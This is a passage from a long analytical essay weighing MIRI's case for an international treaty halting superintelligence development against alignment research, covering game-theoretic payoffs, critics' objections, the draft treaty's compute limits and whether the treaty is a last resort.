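| The builder wins | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| The builder wins | Build | 9 | −1 |
| Everyone dies | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Everyone dies | Build | −11 | −11 |

If leaders expect the builder to win, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and each gets −1, although each would have got 0 if neither had built. A treaty would help them both, but each could gain 9 by cheating on it.

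If leaders expect AI to kill everyone, country A does better by holding back whatever country B does, so neither gains by cheating. Once B is building, its AI will kill A's people anyway, so A saves only 1 unit by holding back but would gain 10 by stopping B. A should therefore be willing to pay for inspections and sanctions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a country's leaders to sign a treaty and help enforce it "out of fear for their own lives".

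Most real leaders would fall somewhere in between. Let *p* be the chance that building kills everyone. Building alone is then worth 9 − 20*p*, compared with 0 for holding back, and building alongside a rival is worth −1 − 10*p*, compared with −10. This gives three ranges:

- If *p* is below 45 per cent, a country should build whatever its rival does.
- If *p* is between 45 and 90 per cent, it should do whatever its rival does.
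- If *p* is above 90 per cent, it should hold back whatever its rival does.

Grace works out the case of a 50 per cent risk, where each country should copy the other. She notes that the payoffs are made up, and that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of building an AI. If extinction is a loss of 100 units for each country instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45 per cent to about 8, while the upper one stays at 90. So a treaty might hold even if leaders put the risk at 10 or 20 per cent, well short of MIRI's near-certainty of death, if each side could see that the other was complying.

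However, a government that has noticed how powerful AI could be, but does not yet take the risk seriously, may be more eager to race than one that has noticed neither the power nor the risk. The essay *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* is named after this worry.

MIRI also has an answer for the leader who still expects to win. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom announcing that they will treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their survival. In the table's terms, these countries have to threaten the leader with an expected loss of more than 9. He can still think they are wrong about AI, as long as he believes the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could mean military force, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. A halt therefore requires belief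 in the danger only among states strong enough to coerce the rest.

### Belief as the missing ingredient

If this is right, the main task is to convince those states. In *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of progress in statements that American politicians of both parties made in the summer of 2025. One called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats we face, and another said the race to be first in AI might be a race to be first to lose control. MIRI has also compiled a memo, updated in October 2026, of statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures. The memo presents them as evidence that China has been willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017.

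Such remarks commit the speakers to very little. A politician can worry aloud about losing control of AI and then vote to subsidise it, and a government can welcome talks without admitting inspectors. But the premise requires only that beliefs can change, and they can change quickly. Grace gives the example of February 2020, when many people revised their views within weeks as news of the coronavirus came in.

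Bourgon acknowledges that the change has not happened yet. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the political will was certainly absent, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, and he again asked for an off switch in the meantime. The most disputed part of MIRI's case is whether leaders who hear its argument will accept it.

### Technologies that governments have held back

Governments already stop a lot of technology, which people who think it is unstoppable forget. Yudkowsky and Soares note in the supplement that every American state requires an examination for hairdressers, though they think the United States has greatly overregulated medicine, housing and nuclear power. They also point out that there has been no large-scale nuclear war in the more than eighty years since the first atomic bomb, although many experts after 1945 predicted one. They think eighty years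 without superintelligence might well be enough.

Grace has a longer list, which includes several technologies that promised large benefits. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have held back from cloning people or altering their genes, without any explicit agreement, even though these technologies might have made them more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

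AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives a reason to think that a halt might be easier than nuclear arms control. Once a technology exists, other countries can copy a design they know works, so it is much easier to prevent an invention than its spread. Nuclear arms control began only after the bomb had been built, while a halt would begin before superintelligence exists. The same article reports that Russia and China relaxed their vaccine rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Governments can abandon restraint in an emergency, and they may see a race with a rival as an emergency.

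The precedents are strong evidence against the claim that states always pursue whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of the things on Grace's list offered a decisive advantage over other countries, and nuclear weapons, which came closest, are still in several countries' arsenals. MIRI's Aaron Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also uses arms control agreements as analogies, and acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

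### Why MIRI rejects a joint project

If the world can cooperate well enough to stop AI, it might seem better to use that cooperation to build it safely. Governments could close every private laboratory and let one international institute continue, with the best researchers and no competitors. Its researchers would have no deadline for solving alignment, so a fair comparison with a halt should assess alignment under these favourable conditions.

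Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*. They compare the institute to an international collaboration of alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold together any more than they could alone. Pooling talent helps when somebody in the group has part of the answer, but MIRI thinks everyone lacks the same basic knowledge about alignment. The institute would still face the first critical try.

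An institute could avoid that danger by studying the problem for fifty years and building nothing powerful, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would be so patient. Its directors might have to refuse thousands of proposals over several decades while brilliant scientists promised them a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the operators at Chernobyl had failed to complete their safety test three times before the disaster in 1986, and that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger the same year after three delays. They suggest that another delay would have been embarrassing in both cases. They admit that they know less about institutions than about AI, and two accidents do not prove much. The officials enforcing a halt would face similar pressure, though applying one prohibition is probably easier than judging each proposal on its merits.

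MIRI objects to attempting alignment with today's researchers instead of the enhanced ones it hopes for. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe people clever enough to expect an engineering project to finish on time and under budget only if it really would.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper by MIRI's governance researchers, examines futures in which one country tries to take control of AI development, governments regulate as lightly as they do today, or rival states sabotage one another's projects. The paper finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them, and concludes that only building an off switch and then halting avoids an unacceptable risk.

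### Katja Grace's argument

Grace published her essay in December 2022, when Yudkowsky still dismissed coordination. She accused people worried about AI of favouring alignment by applying "such different standards of ambition" to alignment and coordination. She imagined them proposing to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, then giving up after fifteen years of work. When somebody in her example suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that coordinating so many people would be delusional. If Yudkowsky had been as easily discouraged about alignment as he was about coordination, she wrote, he would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

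If Grace was right, the bias was in MIRI's earlier position, and MIRI corrected it in 2023. Someone who looks only at MIRI's present position may instead suspect a bias towards treaties.

She argues that coordination often doesn't require countries to sign an agreement that each has a reason to break, which is what people picture when they assume it is difficult. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because people know that it is bad for them. If AI is likely to kill its builders, spreading accurate information might do much to stop them from building it. She also suspects that her colleagues treat any pressure to build AI as irresistible, when real economic forces are often weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

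Grace does not rely on MIRI's pessimism about alignment. She cites a survey of AI researchers in which about half were more pessimistic than she was and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 to 10 per cent. One of her models assumes that an unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and that the opponent puts all its effort into speed. A player who works only on safety has no chance of winning the race, but half the benefit of that work reaches the opponent, and in the model this is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace says her models are probably not very good, but they still show that someone can accept that a rival is racing and be wrong to conclude that they should race too.

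Grace pressed the point further in *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026). She observes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk while claiming that competition forces them to continue, and asks what would prevent four such powerful people from agreeing to pause. China's leader would also have to agree, but she questions why that is supposed to be impossible and whether he is really beyond reason or incentives.

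MIRI answers part of this in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Altman could not save the world even if he wanted to, because OpenAI and Microsoft would oppose a shutdown and might replace him. They want governments to impose the halt on the companies. So the obstacles are more specific than Grace's questions suggest, and asking what the difficulty is does not show that it is small. But she makes a good case that many people declared coordination impossible before examining it. In 2022 she thought some effort to slow AI was probably worthwhile, and was sure only that people should think about it.

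### What the case proves if its premises hold

We can judge both routes by how likely anyone is to survive, given what people know now or can learn before the deadline. If MIRI's premises are true, alignment does badly because it requires a discovery nobody has made, which must then work the first time it is used. A halt does better because it requires leaders to act in their own interest, using methods they mostly have. MIRI can therefore reach both verdicts by one standard, without a prejudice in favour of treaties.

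The premises do not show that a halt is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment has a 1 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that enough leaders will come to believe in the danger in time, and that a halt would then have a 50 per cent chance of working. The halt's overall chance would be 5 per cent, five times that of alignment, but humanity would still probably die. To call a halt "genuinely doable" in the hopeful sense, MIRI would also have to show that enough leaders are likely to believe in time, and the premise that their minds can change does not show that.

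MIRI's pessimism about alignment also lowers its estimate of the technical route's chances. If world leaders come to share that pessimism, it raises the estimate of a treaty's chances, since leaders who expect superintelligence to kill them have no reason to race to build it. This is consistent, but a mistake about alignment would affect both estimates. If there were a 50% chance of aligning a superintelligence and leaders knew it, the technical route would look much better, and a treaty would last only as long as each country trusted its rivals to keep it.

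## The objection that the treaty is judged by an easier test

MIRI's case for a halt is most convincing if world leaders already accept what MIRI says about superintelligence. Critics can fairly ask whether MIRI judges alignment research under an equally favourable assumption. They can also ask why MIRI trusts governments to police a ban when it doesn't trust institutions to do careful research, and why it considers a rough sketch of a treaty acceptable when it criticises alignment researchers for vague plans.

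### What the critics say

A reader with a background in academic social science and national security made the bluntest criticism in a LessWrong post, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. The reviewer wrote that arguing passionately that AI will kill everyone and then pleading for a treaty is like warning that drug cartels are about to fight a war on your street and then asking the homeowners' association to condemn violence. The reviewer found it jarring that such a pessimistic book ended with "rosy optimism" about international cooperation, and compared this with the hopes behind the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which outlawed war a decade before the Second World War.

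The homeowners' association is a poor comparison in one respect, because the cartels do not belong to it, whereas the countries that would sign MIRI's treaty are the ones in the race. A truce between the cartels would be a closer match. The pact had no inspectors, whereas MIRI's treaty would have them. The reviewer's better precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which a United Nations commission would have supervised all nuclear projects and the United States would then have destroyed its bombs. The plan failed, in circumstances that the reviewer considers much more favourable than today's.

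When a commenter asked for a better idea, the reviewer had none, and replied that with a more realistic political analysis the book might just be called "Everyone's Going to Die". The reviewer listed some measures that would at least match the size of the threat, such as a world government that banned AI, but did not expect them to work either. The reviewer is accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of a double standard, and thinks that if they judged politics as strictly as they judge engineering, they would have no hope in either.

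Most other critics make different complaints. A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in India's World expects many readers to dismiss a global halt as impossible. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the proposal would outlaw promising progress. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critic says that the book comes close to putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket. Someone could agree with all three points and still think MIRI judges alignment research and the treaty by the same standard.

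In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating evidence about AI unevenly. She calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because they cite facts about present-day systems when these help their argument and fall back on pure reasoning when they don't. On the treaty, she says only that mainstream safety organisations think MIRI's policies are impossible to implement and would wreck the world economy if governments tried. No arms-control scholar seems to have made the charge of double standards in a published review, so the best support for it comes from MIRI's own statements.

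### Favourable conditions

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins its answer to whether some nations would reject a ban with "Not if they understand the threat." MIRI's best-known estimate about AI makes no such favorable assumption. In *The Problem*, MIRI describes human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not intervene, a condition under which both governments and AI companies stay much as they are.

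One way to test for unequal treatment is to swap the conditions. Suppose AI developers understood the danger and acted on it, while world leaders stayed as they are. The treaty would then have almost no chance, since Bourgon himself says the political will is absent.

Alignment would do better, but how much better depends on which developers agreed with MIRI. Those who did would stop training more powerful systems and put their best people on the problem. If only the leading companies did this, they would gain a few years before others caught up, as Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin*. If every developer in the world did it, they would have carried out the halt without a treaty. That would help alignment most, but how much would depend on how well researchers could use the time.

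Yudkowsky and Soares have given different reasons for their pessimism about alignment, both of which appear in the comments on MIRI's 2024 strategy update. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he no longer expected this civilisation to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, unless it first made people more intelligent. Soares, in an earlier essay, denied that his pessimism came from the technical difficulty. He thought alignment was a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat trickier than most. He had lost hope because "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits", and he did not expect most people to see the need until it was too late.

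The table sets out how each route fares under each condition.

| Condition | Alignment | The halt |
|---|---|---|
| People as they are | Almost certain to fail in time | Almost no chance, because the political will is missing |
| The relevant people understand the danger | Yudkowsky: still out of reach without enhanced researchers. Soares, in his earlier essay: a normal scientific problem | "Not unrealistic", in the supplement's view |

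When MIRI calls alignment nearly hopeless and a halt achievable, it assesses alignment assuming people stay as they are, but assesses a halt assuming they understand the danger. The earlier example with invented numbers did the same. It gave alignment a 1 per cent chance of success and a halt 5 per cent, which allowed for a 10 per cent chance that leaders would come to understand the danger in time. Suppose developers also have a 10 per cent chance of understanding the danger in time, and alignment's chance of success stays at 1 per cent if they don't.

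- If alignment would have a 20 per cent chance with developers who understood, its overall chance is 2.9 per cent, and the halt's lead shrinks to less than double.
- If that figure were 50 per cent, alignment's overall chance would be 5.9 per cent, slightly better than the halt's.

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about the science would put the figure for developers who understand close to 1 per cent, and the ranking would not change, but a reader who holds the view in Soares's essay might put the figure much higher.

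MIRI's best reply is that persuasion cannot supply the science that alignment lacks. A president convinced of the danger can order data centres to close, but an AI developer convinced of it still does not know how to align a superintelligence. This is a good reason to expect understanding of the danger to help a halt more than it helps alignment.

The reply is weaker against Soares's essay, because there he also blamed a failure of persuasion. AI researchers are a smaller audience than the world's politicians and know the subject far better. If he could not convince them, it is odd to expect him to convince presidents. He could answer that researchers would have to accept MIRI's view of which problems are the hard ones, whereas a president only has to accept that nobody can yet control a superintelligence. Soares may also have become more pessimistic about the science since he wrote the essay.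 In a passage Kraus quotes from their 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky say that humanity cannot meet the challenge with anything like its current knowledge and skill.

The company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction are still building AI, which is some evidence that understanding the threat may not be enough. A chief executive who stopped alone would lose to competitors, while a government could stop all the companies in its country at once, so political leaders might behave better than executives. But the executives also put the risk well below MIRI's figure. If this is why they continue, then "understand the threat" has to mean more than taking the danger seriously, and fewer leaders will meet the condition. Grace's model of a race suggests that a treaty could still work with less worried leaders if each could see the others complying.

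Yudkowsky and Soares use North Korea to show that even reckless states avoid destroying themselves. They write that it built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them, because it understands that nobody would win. However, North Korea did build the weapons, and with superintelligence, building it would be the fatal step. The example is reassuring only if the country's leaders would see building superintelligence as suicide, which is in dispute.

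Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* (2025), also thinks the difficulty is getting countries to agree to a treaty. He has never doubted that major countries could run a decent arms-control regime if they all agreed to one, because they have done so several times. The book's discussion of chip monitoring reminds him of socialists debating which jobs they will hold in the commune after the revolution, and he would rather hear how to reach that agreement.

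The book's final chapter has a partial answer. As Alexander summarises it, politicians should signal that they would join a treaty if enough other powers did, and everyone else should vote, protest and spread the word. The request to politicians is sensible, because a government that promises to stop only if its rivals stop loses little if they refuse, and no leader has to be the first to act on a belief that the others may not share. The public may also be easier to move than Alexander's joke suggests, since he reports that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI are against it.

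But MIRI's leaders also seem to expect less from public fear when it might make AI development safer than when it might lead to a treaty. Kraus thinks that job losses, scams and other visible harms could alarm people before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that governments might respond. Yudkowsky and Soares grant in the supplement that alarm may grow, but play it down because humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". If that is true, it should lower their hopes for a treaty too. Yet MIRI's 2024 update listed a major AI disaster among the things that might make politicians more receptive.

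Much of the objection therefore stands. MIRI can defend its ranking of the two routes if Yudkowsky is right about the science, but it describes them under different assumptions about how people will behave. It would be fairer to say that both look bad with people as they are, and that a change of mind among the powerful would help a halt much more than it would help alignment.

### Competence

MIRI thinks poorly of the institutions that would have to handle alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a joint international project partly because they expect its directors to give in to impatient scientists. Yudkowsky also wrote on Twitter that our civilisation and its academic bureaucracy cannot tell whether alignment work is "real or bogus". Yet under the treaty, governments would set up a new international bureaucracy with authority over the world's AI chips.

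Wei Dai, who has argued with MIRI about its strategy since at least 2011, immediately pointed out in reply that if Yudkowsky is right, policymakers cannot tell that he is. They would have to choose between experts who disagree about a technical subject, a kind of choice that Yudkowsky thinks institutions make badly.

A participant who wrote of MIRI as "we" answered that policymakers do not need to judge everything MIRI believes. It is hard for them to establish that a solution is generations away, but they can more easily find out that the problem is unsolved, that the field has no agreed way to solve it, and that many of the field's leaders see a serious chance that it won't be solved in time. This is a fair answer, although such evidence supports a smaller claim than MIRI's near-certainty of extinction. It may still be enough to justify a halt, given how much is at stake.

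Forbidding something can also take less skill than building it safely. A town council that could not run a nuclear power station can still refuse permission for one. It does not need to know how a reactor might fail, and if its officials are lazy or overcautious, usually nobody builds the station.

Parts of the halt would be as simple as this. In MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a new International Superintelligence Agency applies three rules to the training of AI:

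- Anyone may carry out a training run of less than 10^22 operations without asking.
- Governments must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to the agency before they begin.
- Runs above 10^24 operations are illegal.

An official who enforces the treaty's upper limit on computation has to count chips and the hours they run, but does not need to know the AI's goals. Governments already do this kind of work when they track uranium.

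However, the same draft gives the agency harder jobs. For runs in the middle range, its staff would examine the training code, monitor the AI during training and order a pause if they saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Unless they extended the deadline, failing to respond within 30 days would count as approval. Two-thirds of the agency's council could also allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, as long as the agency's director considered them safe. The article on training sets no upper limit for these exceptions.

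These are judgements about whether an AI is safe, and MIRI doubts that present institutions can make them. It could answer that the AIs in question would be much weaker than a superintelligence, so the agency could survive its mistakes. That is probably true of the middle range but less clear for the exceptions, where companies would have good reason to describe a powerful general system as a medical one. MIRI offers the exceptions so that the world loses less from a halt, but each one requires institutions to make some of the judgements MIRI does not trust them to make. Dropping the exceptions would remove the inconsistency but make the treaty less attractive.

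The agency would also need to act fast. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and would decide by majority vote if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. Anyone who doubts that a research institute's directors could say no to their scientists might also doubt this arrangement.

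The record of treaties on dangerous weapons is mixed. From 1975 until the early 1990s the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western intelligence agencies failed to detect the programme for most of that time. But the convention had no inspectors, so this is weak evidence about a treaty that would have them. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which suggests that the treaty delayed a determined government but could not stop it.

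MIRI's side has described this record in very different ways. *The Alignment Problem*, a summary of Yudkowsky's views that another writer posted a month after *AGI Ruin*, says he believes that nuclear weapons are the easiest thing in the world to coordinate on and that humanity has mostly failed to do so. By 2025, he and Soares were writing in the supplement that humanity had done "a pretty good job at managing nuclear proliferation". The earlier words are not Yudkowsky's own, and the summary's writer did not share his pessimism, so they cannot prove that he changed his reading of the evidence to suit his policy. Both descriptions are also partly true. In its annotations to the draft treaty, MIRI credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but lists India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as states that got the bomb anyway. This does not settle how many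 such exceptions a halt could survive.

Wei Dai raised the further worry that alignment research might appear to make progress in the next few years, and that most people would be unable to tell if the progress was fake. A halt that lasted for decades would face this problem repeatedly. AI companies, with a lot of money at stake, would announce that they had solved alignment. Governments that cannot recognise a bogus solution would have to reject every solution, including a real one, or risk catastrophe by accepting one that doesn't work.

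MIRI would presumably tell governments to reject every proposed solution until much more intelligent people could check it, and a government can follow that rule without understanding alignment. The objection therefore mostly fails against the ban, because counting chips and rejecting proposals are easier than building a safe superintelligence. It is stronger against the exceptions, and against any plan to lift the ban that relies on today's institutions to decide when alignment is solved.

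### Detail

Yudkowsky and Soares have little patience with vague plans for alignment. In a passage that Collier quotes, they again bring up alchemists, and compare optimistic researchers to them for "proclaiming their grand philosophical principles". (Collier replies that real alchemists wrote painfully specific texts, with more laboratory notes than grand theory.)

MIRI is gentler with its own treaty. It repeatedly says that it lacks expertise in international law, warns readers to treat many of the numbers as guesses, and leaves most of the details to annexes that it does not write in full. If an AI company's plan for aligning superintelligence had the same disclaimers and omissions, MIRI would probably criticize it harshly.

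Participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether it is fair to ask for more. One had often heard the objection that nobody knows what the technical terms of an AI treaty would be. The participant accepted this but denied that it was an obstacle, because countries with a clear, shared goal can work out the rules as they negotiate. Nuclear arms control developed this way. Governments agreed that they did not want a nuclear war, and made separate treaties on testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals as each problem came up.

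The same participant used the World Health Organization's pandemic treaty as a contrast. In 2021 the member states agreed that they urgently needed a binding agreement, but not on what it should do. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted money for health systems or more attention to animal diseases. The participant thought the result was a jumble without real commitments. By this standard, MIRI's treaty is in better shape than its unfinished annexes suggest, because everyone who wants it agrees that nobody should build an unsafe superintelligence.

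Another participant pointed out that MIRI had published a draft. The first replied that no such draft would decide what a real treaty said. Someone else compared treaty negotiations to trade talks, in which neither government knows the other's limits until they start to bargain, and concluded that it was too early to say that China or the United States would never agree.

The defence is reasonable, but the Baruch Plan is a problem for it. The Soviet Union answered the plan with its own proposal to prevent the production and use of atomic weapons. The two powers shared a stated goal but disagreed about how to reach it, and more than twenty years passed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Details can be the hardest part of a negotiation when they determine which side has to trust the other first, and MIRI does not think the world has twenty years to settle them.

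There is a better reason to be lenient with the treaty, which is that governments can change its terms if they turn out to be wrong. The draft is specific enough to show how this would work. It would require governments to put any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a type of chip that companies use to train AI, into a facility that the agency monitors. At their theoretical top speed, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would therefore need:

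- about a week to carry out 10^22 operations, the point at which governments must report a training run
- about ten weeks to carry out 10^23 operations, the draft's limit for further training of an existing AI
- about two years to carry out 10^24 operations, the limit for any training run

Real training runs usually reach less than half of the top speed, so the times would at least double. Even so, somebody could break the limit on further training in about half a year with machines that no inspector would visit. This looks like a flaw in the draft, but negotiators could reduce it simply by lowering the chip limit. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a limit of eight chips, which would double all the times again. A researcher who finds a flaw in an alignment method can't fix it by agreement, because a vote doesn't change how an AI responds to its training.

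Some of the treaty's numbers depend on facts that governments cannot negotiate. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AI would need. The anonymous reviewer with the national security background was unimpressed by the treaty but found this one of the book's more persuasive points. MIRI's limits are guesses about this amount, and they deserve the scrutiny that MIRI would give to a guess about alignment. The safer mistake for negotiators is to set the limits too low, because the world would lose some useful AI but they could raise the limits later. They could also lower limits that were too high, but only if they noticed the mistake before somebody trained the AI they wanted to prevent.

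## The reading of the treaty as a last resort

Someone could accept everything MIRI says about the difficulty of alignment and still distrust its reasons for hoping for a treaty. On this view, MIRI settled on a treaty because research had failed and it needed a new plan, even though treaties had not become likely. The change in its language adds to the suspicion. Bourgon called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" in January 2024, and by 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were calling the task "genuinely doable".

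MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments. The words in brackets could mean more hopeful than before, or more hopeful than about alignment. The second could be true even if MIRI thought a treaty no more likely than before. For example, if someone's estimate for alignment falls from 10 per cent to 1 while their estimate for a treaty stays at 3 per cent, the treaty becomes their best option.

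### Three versions of the charge

A doctor has tried every standard drug on a patient and now recommends an experimental one that helps 3 patients in 100. She could tell the patient this figure and explain that nothing else is left. She could withhold the figure and say that they can beat the disease. Or she could find the situation so hard to bear that she comes to believe the drug will probably work, and sincerely tell the patient so.

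MIRI might likewise be choosing a last resort openly, presenting it to the public as a promising plan, or deceiving itself into believing it is one. Only the last two would be faults. A doctor who hides the figure misleads her patient, while a doctor who has talked herself into believing in the drug has misjudged it and may not look for anything better.

MIRI was open about this in January 2024. Bourgon gave the low estimate and the comparison with other plans in the same sentence, and he warned readers against piling up optimistic assumptions until they were no longer reasoning about the real world. MIRI would not have published that if it were trying to pass off a desperate measure as a good plan.

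Wishful thinking is harder to detect, because the person would sincerely deny it. One sign would be becoming hopeful about a treaty as soon as one lost hope in alignment. Yudkowsky's record does not show this. By April 2022 he had lost nearly all hope in alignment, but he was just as gloomy about coordination, and he seems to have stayed that way until the public's reaction to his warnings surprised him in early 2023. This timing does not completely rule out wishful thinking, since people with nothing else to hope for may give too much weight to the first good news they get.

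### Why a last resort can be rational

Suppose, for illustration, that alignment has a 1 per cent chance of saving humanity and a treaty has a 3 per cent chance. If the two are independent and either would be enough, humanity's chance of survival is just under 4 per cent. The treaty would almost certainly fail, but it would be three times as likely to succeed as alignment. Rejecting it because 3 per cent is low would reduce humanity's chance of survival to 1 per cent.

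Which route to fund still depends on how much extra work on each would help, and extra work can help less as more people join. In the next example, also invented, a donor can pay for three teams, each of which can work on either route. The table gives the gain in the chance of survival, in percentage points.

| Team | Gain from work on the treaty | Gain from work on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| First on that route | 1.0 | 0.3 |
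| Second on that route | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Third on that route | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The donor should put two teams on the treaty and one on alignment, for a total gain of 1.8 points. Putting all three on the treaty would gain 1.7, and all three on alignment 0.9. The starting chances of 3 and 1 per cent do not affect the calculation.

A commenter on MIRI's strategy update on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how best to divide additional effort between a halt and enhancing human intelligence. Bourgon's statement that other plans seemed even less likely to succeed does not answer this, because it compares the plans' chances of success but not how much additional effort would raise each one.

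MIRI came closer to an answer in its communications strategy of May 2024, where it argued that it was well placed to ask bluntly for a shutdown because hardly anyone else was asking for one. This is an argument from neglectedness, the idea that extra work achieves more where few others are doing it. It could justify MIRI's choice even if a treaty were less likely to succeed than alignment.

### Log odds

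Yudkowsky measures dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of survival. He meant this measure for people who think they will probably lose. A project that raises the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent adds about one bit.

Bits are useful because they add up. If humanity's chance of survival starts at 1 per cent and seven projects each double the odds, it rises to 56 per cent. The first project adds only about 1 percentage point and the seventh adds 17, but they contribute equally, since without any one of the seven the final figure would be 39 per cent. People working on the first project therefore have no reason to think their work is pointless. Yudkowsky told readers not to count on this outcome, because he expected further bad news to outweigh the gains.

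The measure does not favour a treaty over alignment. If two plans start from the same chance of survival and their effects are certain, whichever adds more bits also adds more percentage points. When the effects are uncertain, a person who took the measure literally and tried to gain as many bits as possible on average could even choose the worse plan. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 per cent and there are two options:

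- A research programme is certain to raise the chance to 2 per cent, a gain of about 1 bit.
- A treaty campaign has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 20 per cent and otherwise achieves nothing. The average chance of survival is 2.9 per cent, but the average gain is less than half a bit.

Someone who simply wants humanity to survive should choose the campaign. Thinking in log odds can help pessimists keep working, but it is a poor way to choose between a modest plan and a long shot like MIRI's campaign.

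### "Play to your outs"

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply posted on LessWrong in April 2022, a user called landfish complained that the phrase "die with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who has accepted death. Landfish preferred "play to your outs", an expression used by players of the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose on the next turn unless she draws one of 2 particular cards from the 20 left in her deck. She should play so that drawing either card would win her the game, even though she will lose nine times out of ten.

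Landfish thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy with a better attitude. Several commenters objected that card players know what is in their deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People who think they have found the only way out may take risks that ruin other ways out they had not noticed. One commenter wrote that some people would regard having much more time to find a solution as an out, but that it is easy to imagine bad plans for getting that time, with terrible side effects.

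The commenter was not discussing treaties, but the halt MIRI proposes is a plan for buying time, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing it might require military force. Gambling everything on one card makes sense for a player who is sure to lose, but it makes sense for humanity only if MIRI is right that humanity is otherwise almost certain to lose.

Landfish answered that people should spend much of their time looking for outs, but also thought it legitimate to work on something that has to succeed for humanity to survive, even if the other things that must go right are unlikely to come together in time. MIRI thinks a halt is such a thing. In December 2024, it wrote that without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research, a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was "extremely likely" (MIRI 2024). If so, humanity is very unlikely to survive without a halt,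 which is a strong reason to work for one but is not evidence that governments will agree to it.

### What this defence gives up

If MIRI defends the treaty as the best of several poor options, that defence does not show that the treaty is achievable. The treaty could be three times as likely to succeed as alignment research whether its chance of success is 3 per cent or 0.03 per cent. To tell people that they can win, MIRI needs evidence about treaties themselves, such as the small number of companies that make advanced chips, or signs that politicians are changing their minds. MIRI has evidence of both kinds, but comparing the treaty with alignment research does not strengthen it.

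The defence also depends on believing that the alternatives are nearly hopeless, and Bourgon does not always believe this. He told Clearer Thinking that on his more optimistic days he puts the chance of things going very badly at perhaps 25 per cent and thinks people will more than likely "figure something out". If he is not counting on a treaty for that, some other route to survival must look fairly good to him on those days, and a treaty would be a precaution rather than a last resort. He would still want one, because he would not board an aeroplane that had a 25 per cent chance of crashing. That is a good reason for a halt, but it does not show that every other plan is even less likely to work.

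### From "very unlikely" to "doable"

The change in wording has several possible innocent explanations. One is that MIRI received good news between January 2024 and the book's publication in 2025. Bourgon said in 2026 that he had been "heartened and surprised" by policymakers in Washington, many of whom thought the AI companies' plans sounded crazy once he explained them. This could justify somewhat more hope. But in November 2025, after the book came out, Scher and colleagues wrote in MIRI's draft agreement that the political will for it did not yet exist, and Bourgon agreed six months later. Yudkowsky and Soares mention no new evidence on the page where they call the task doable.

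The two statements also have different authors. Bourgon wrote the 2024 update, although he thanked Soares for his thoughts on it, while Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the supplement. This does not explain much, since Yudkowsky is usually gloomier than MIRI's other public voices and one would expect his version to be less encouraging than Bourgon's. He and Soares could be gloomier about AI and more hopeful about treaties, but they would then have to explain why they were more hopeful than MIRI had been in 2024.

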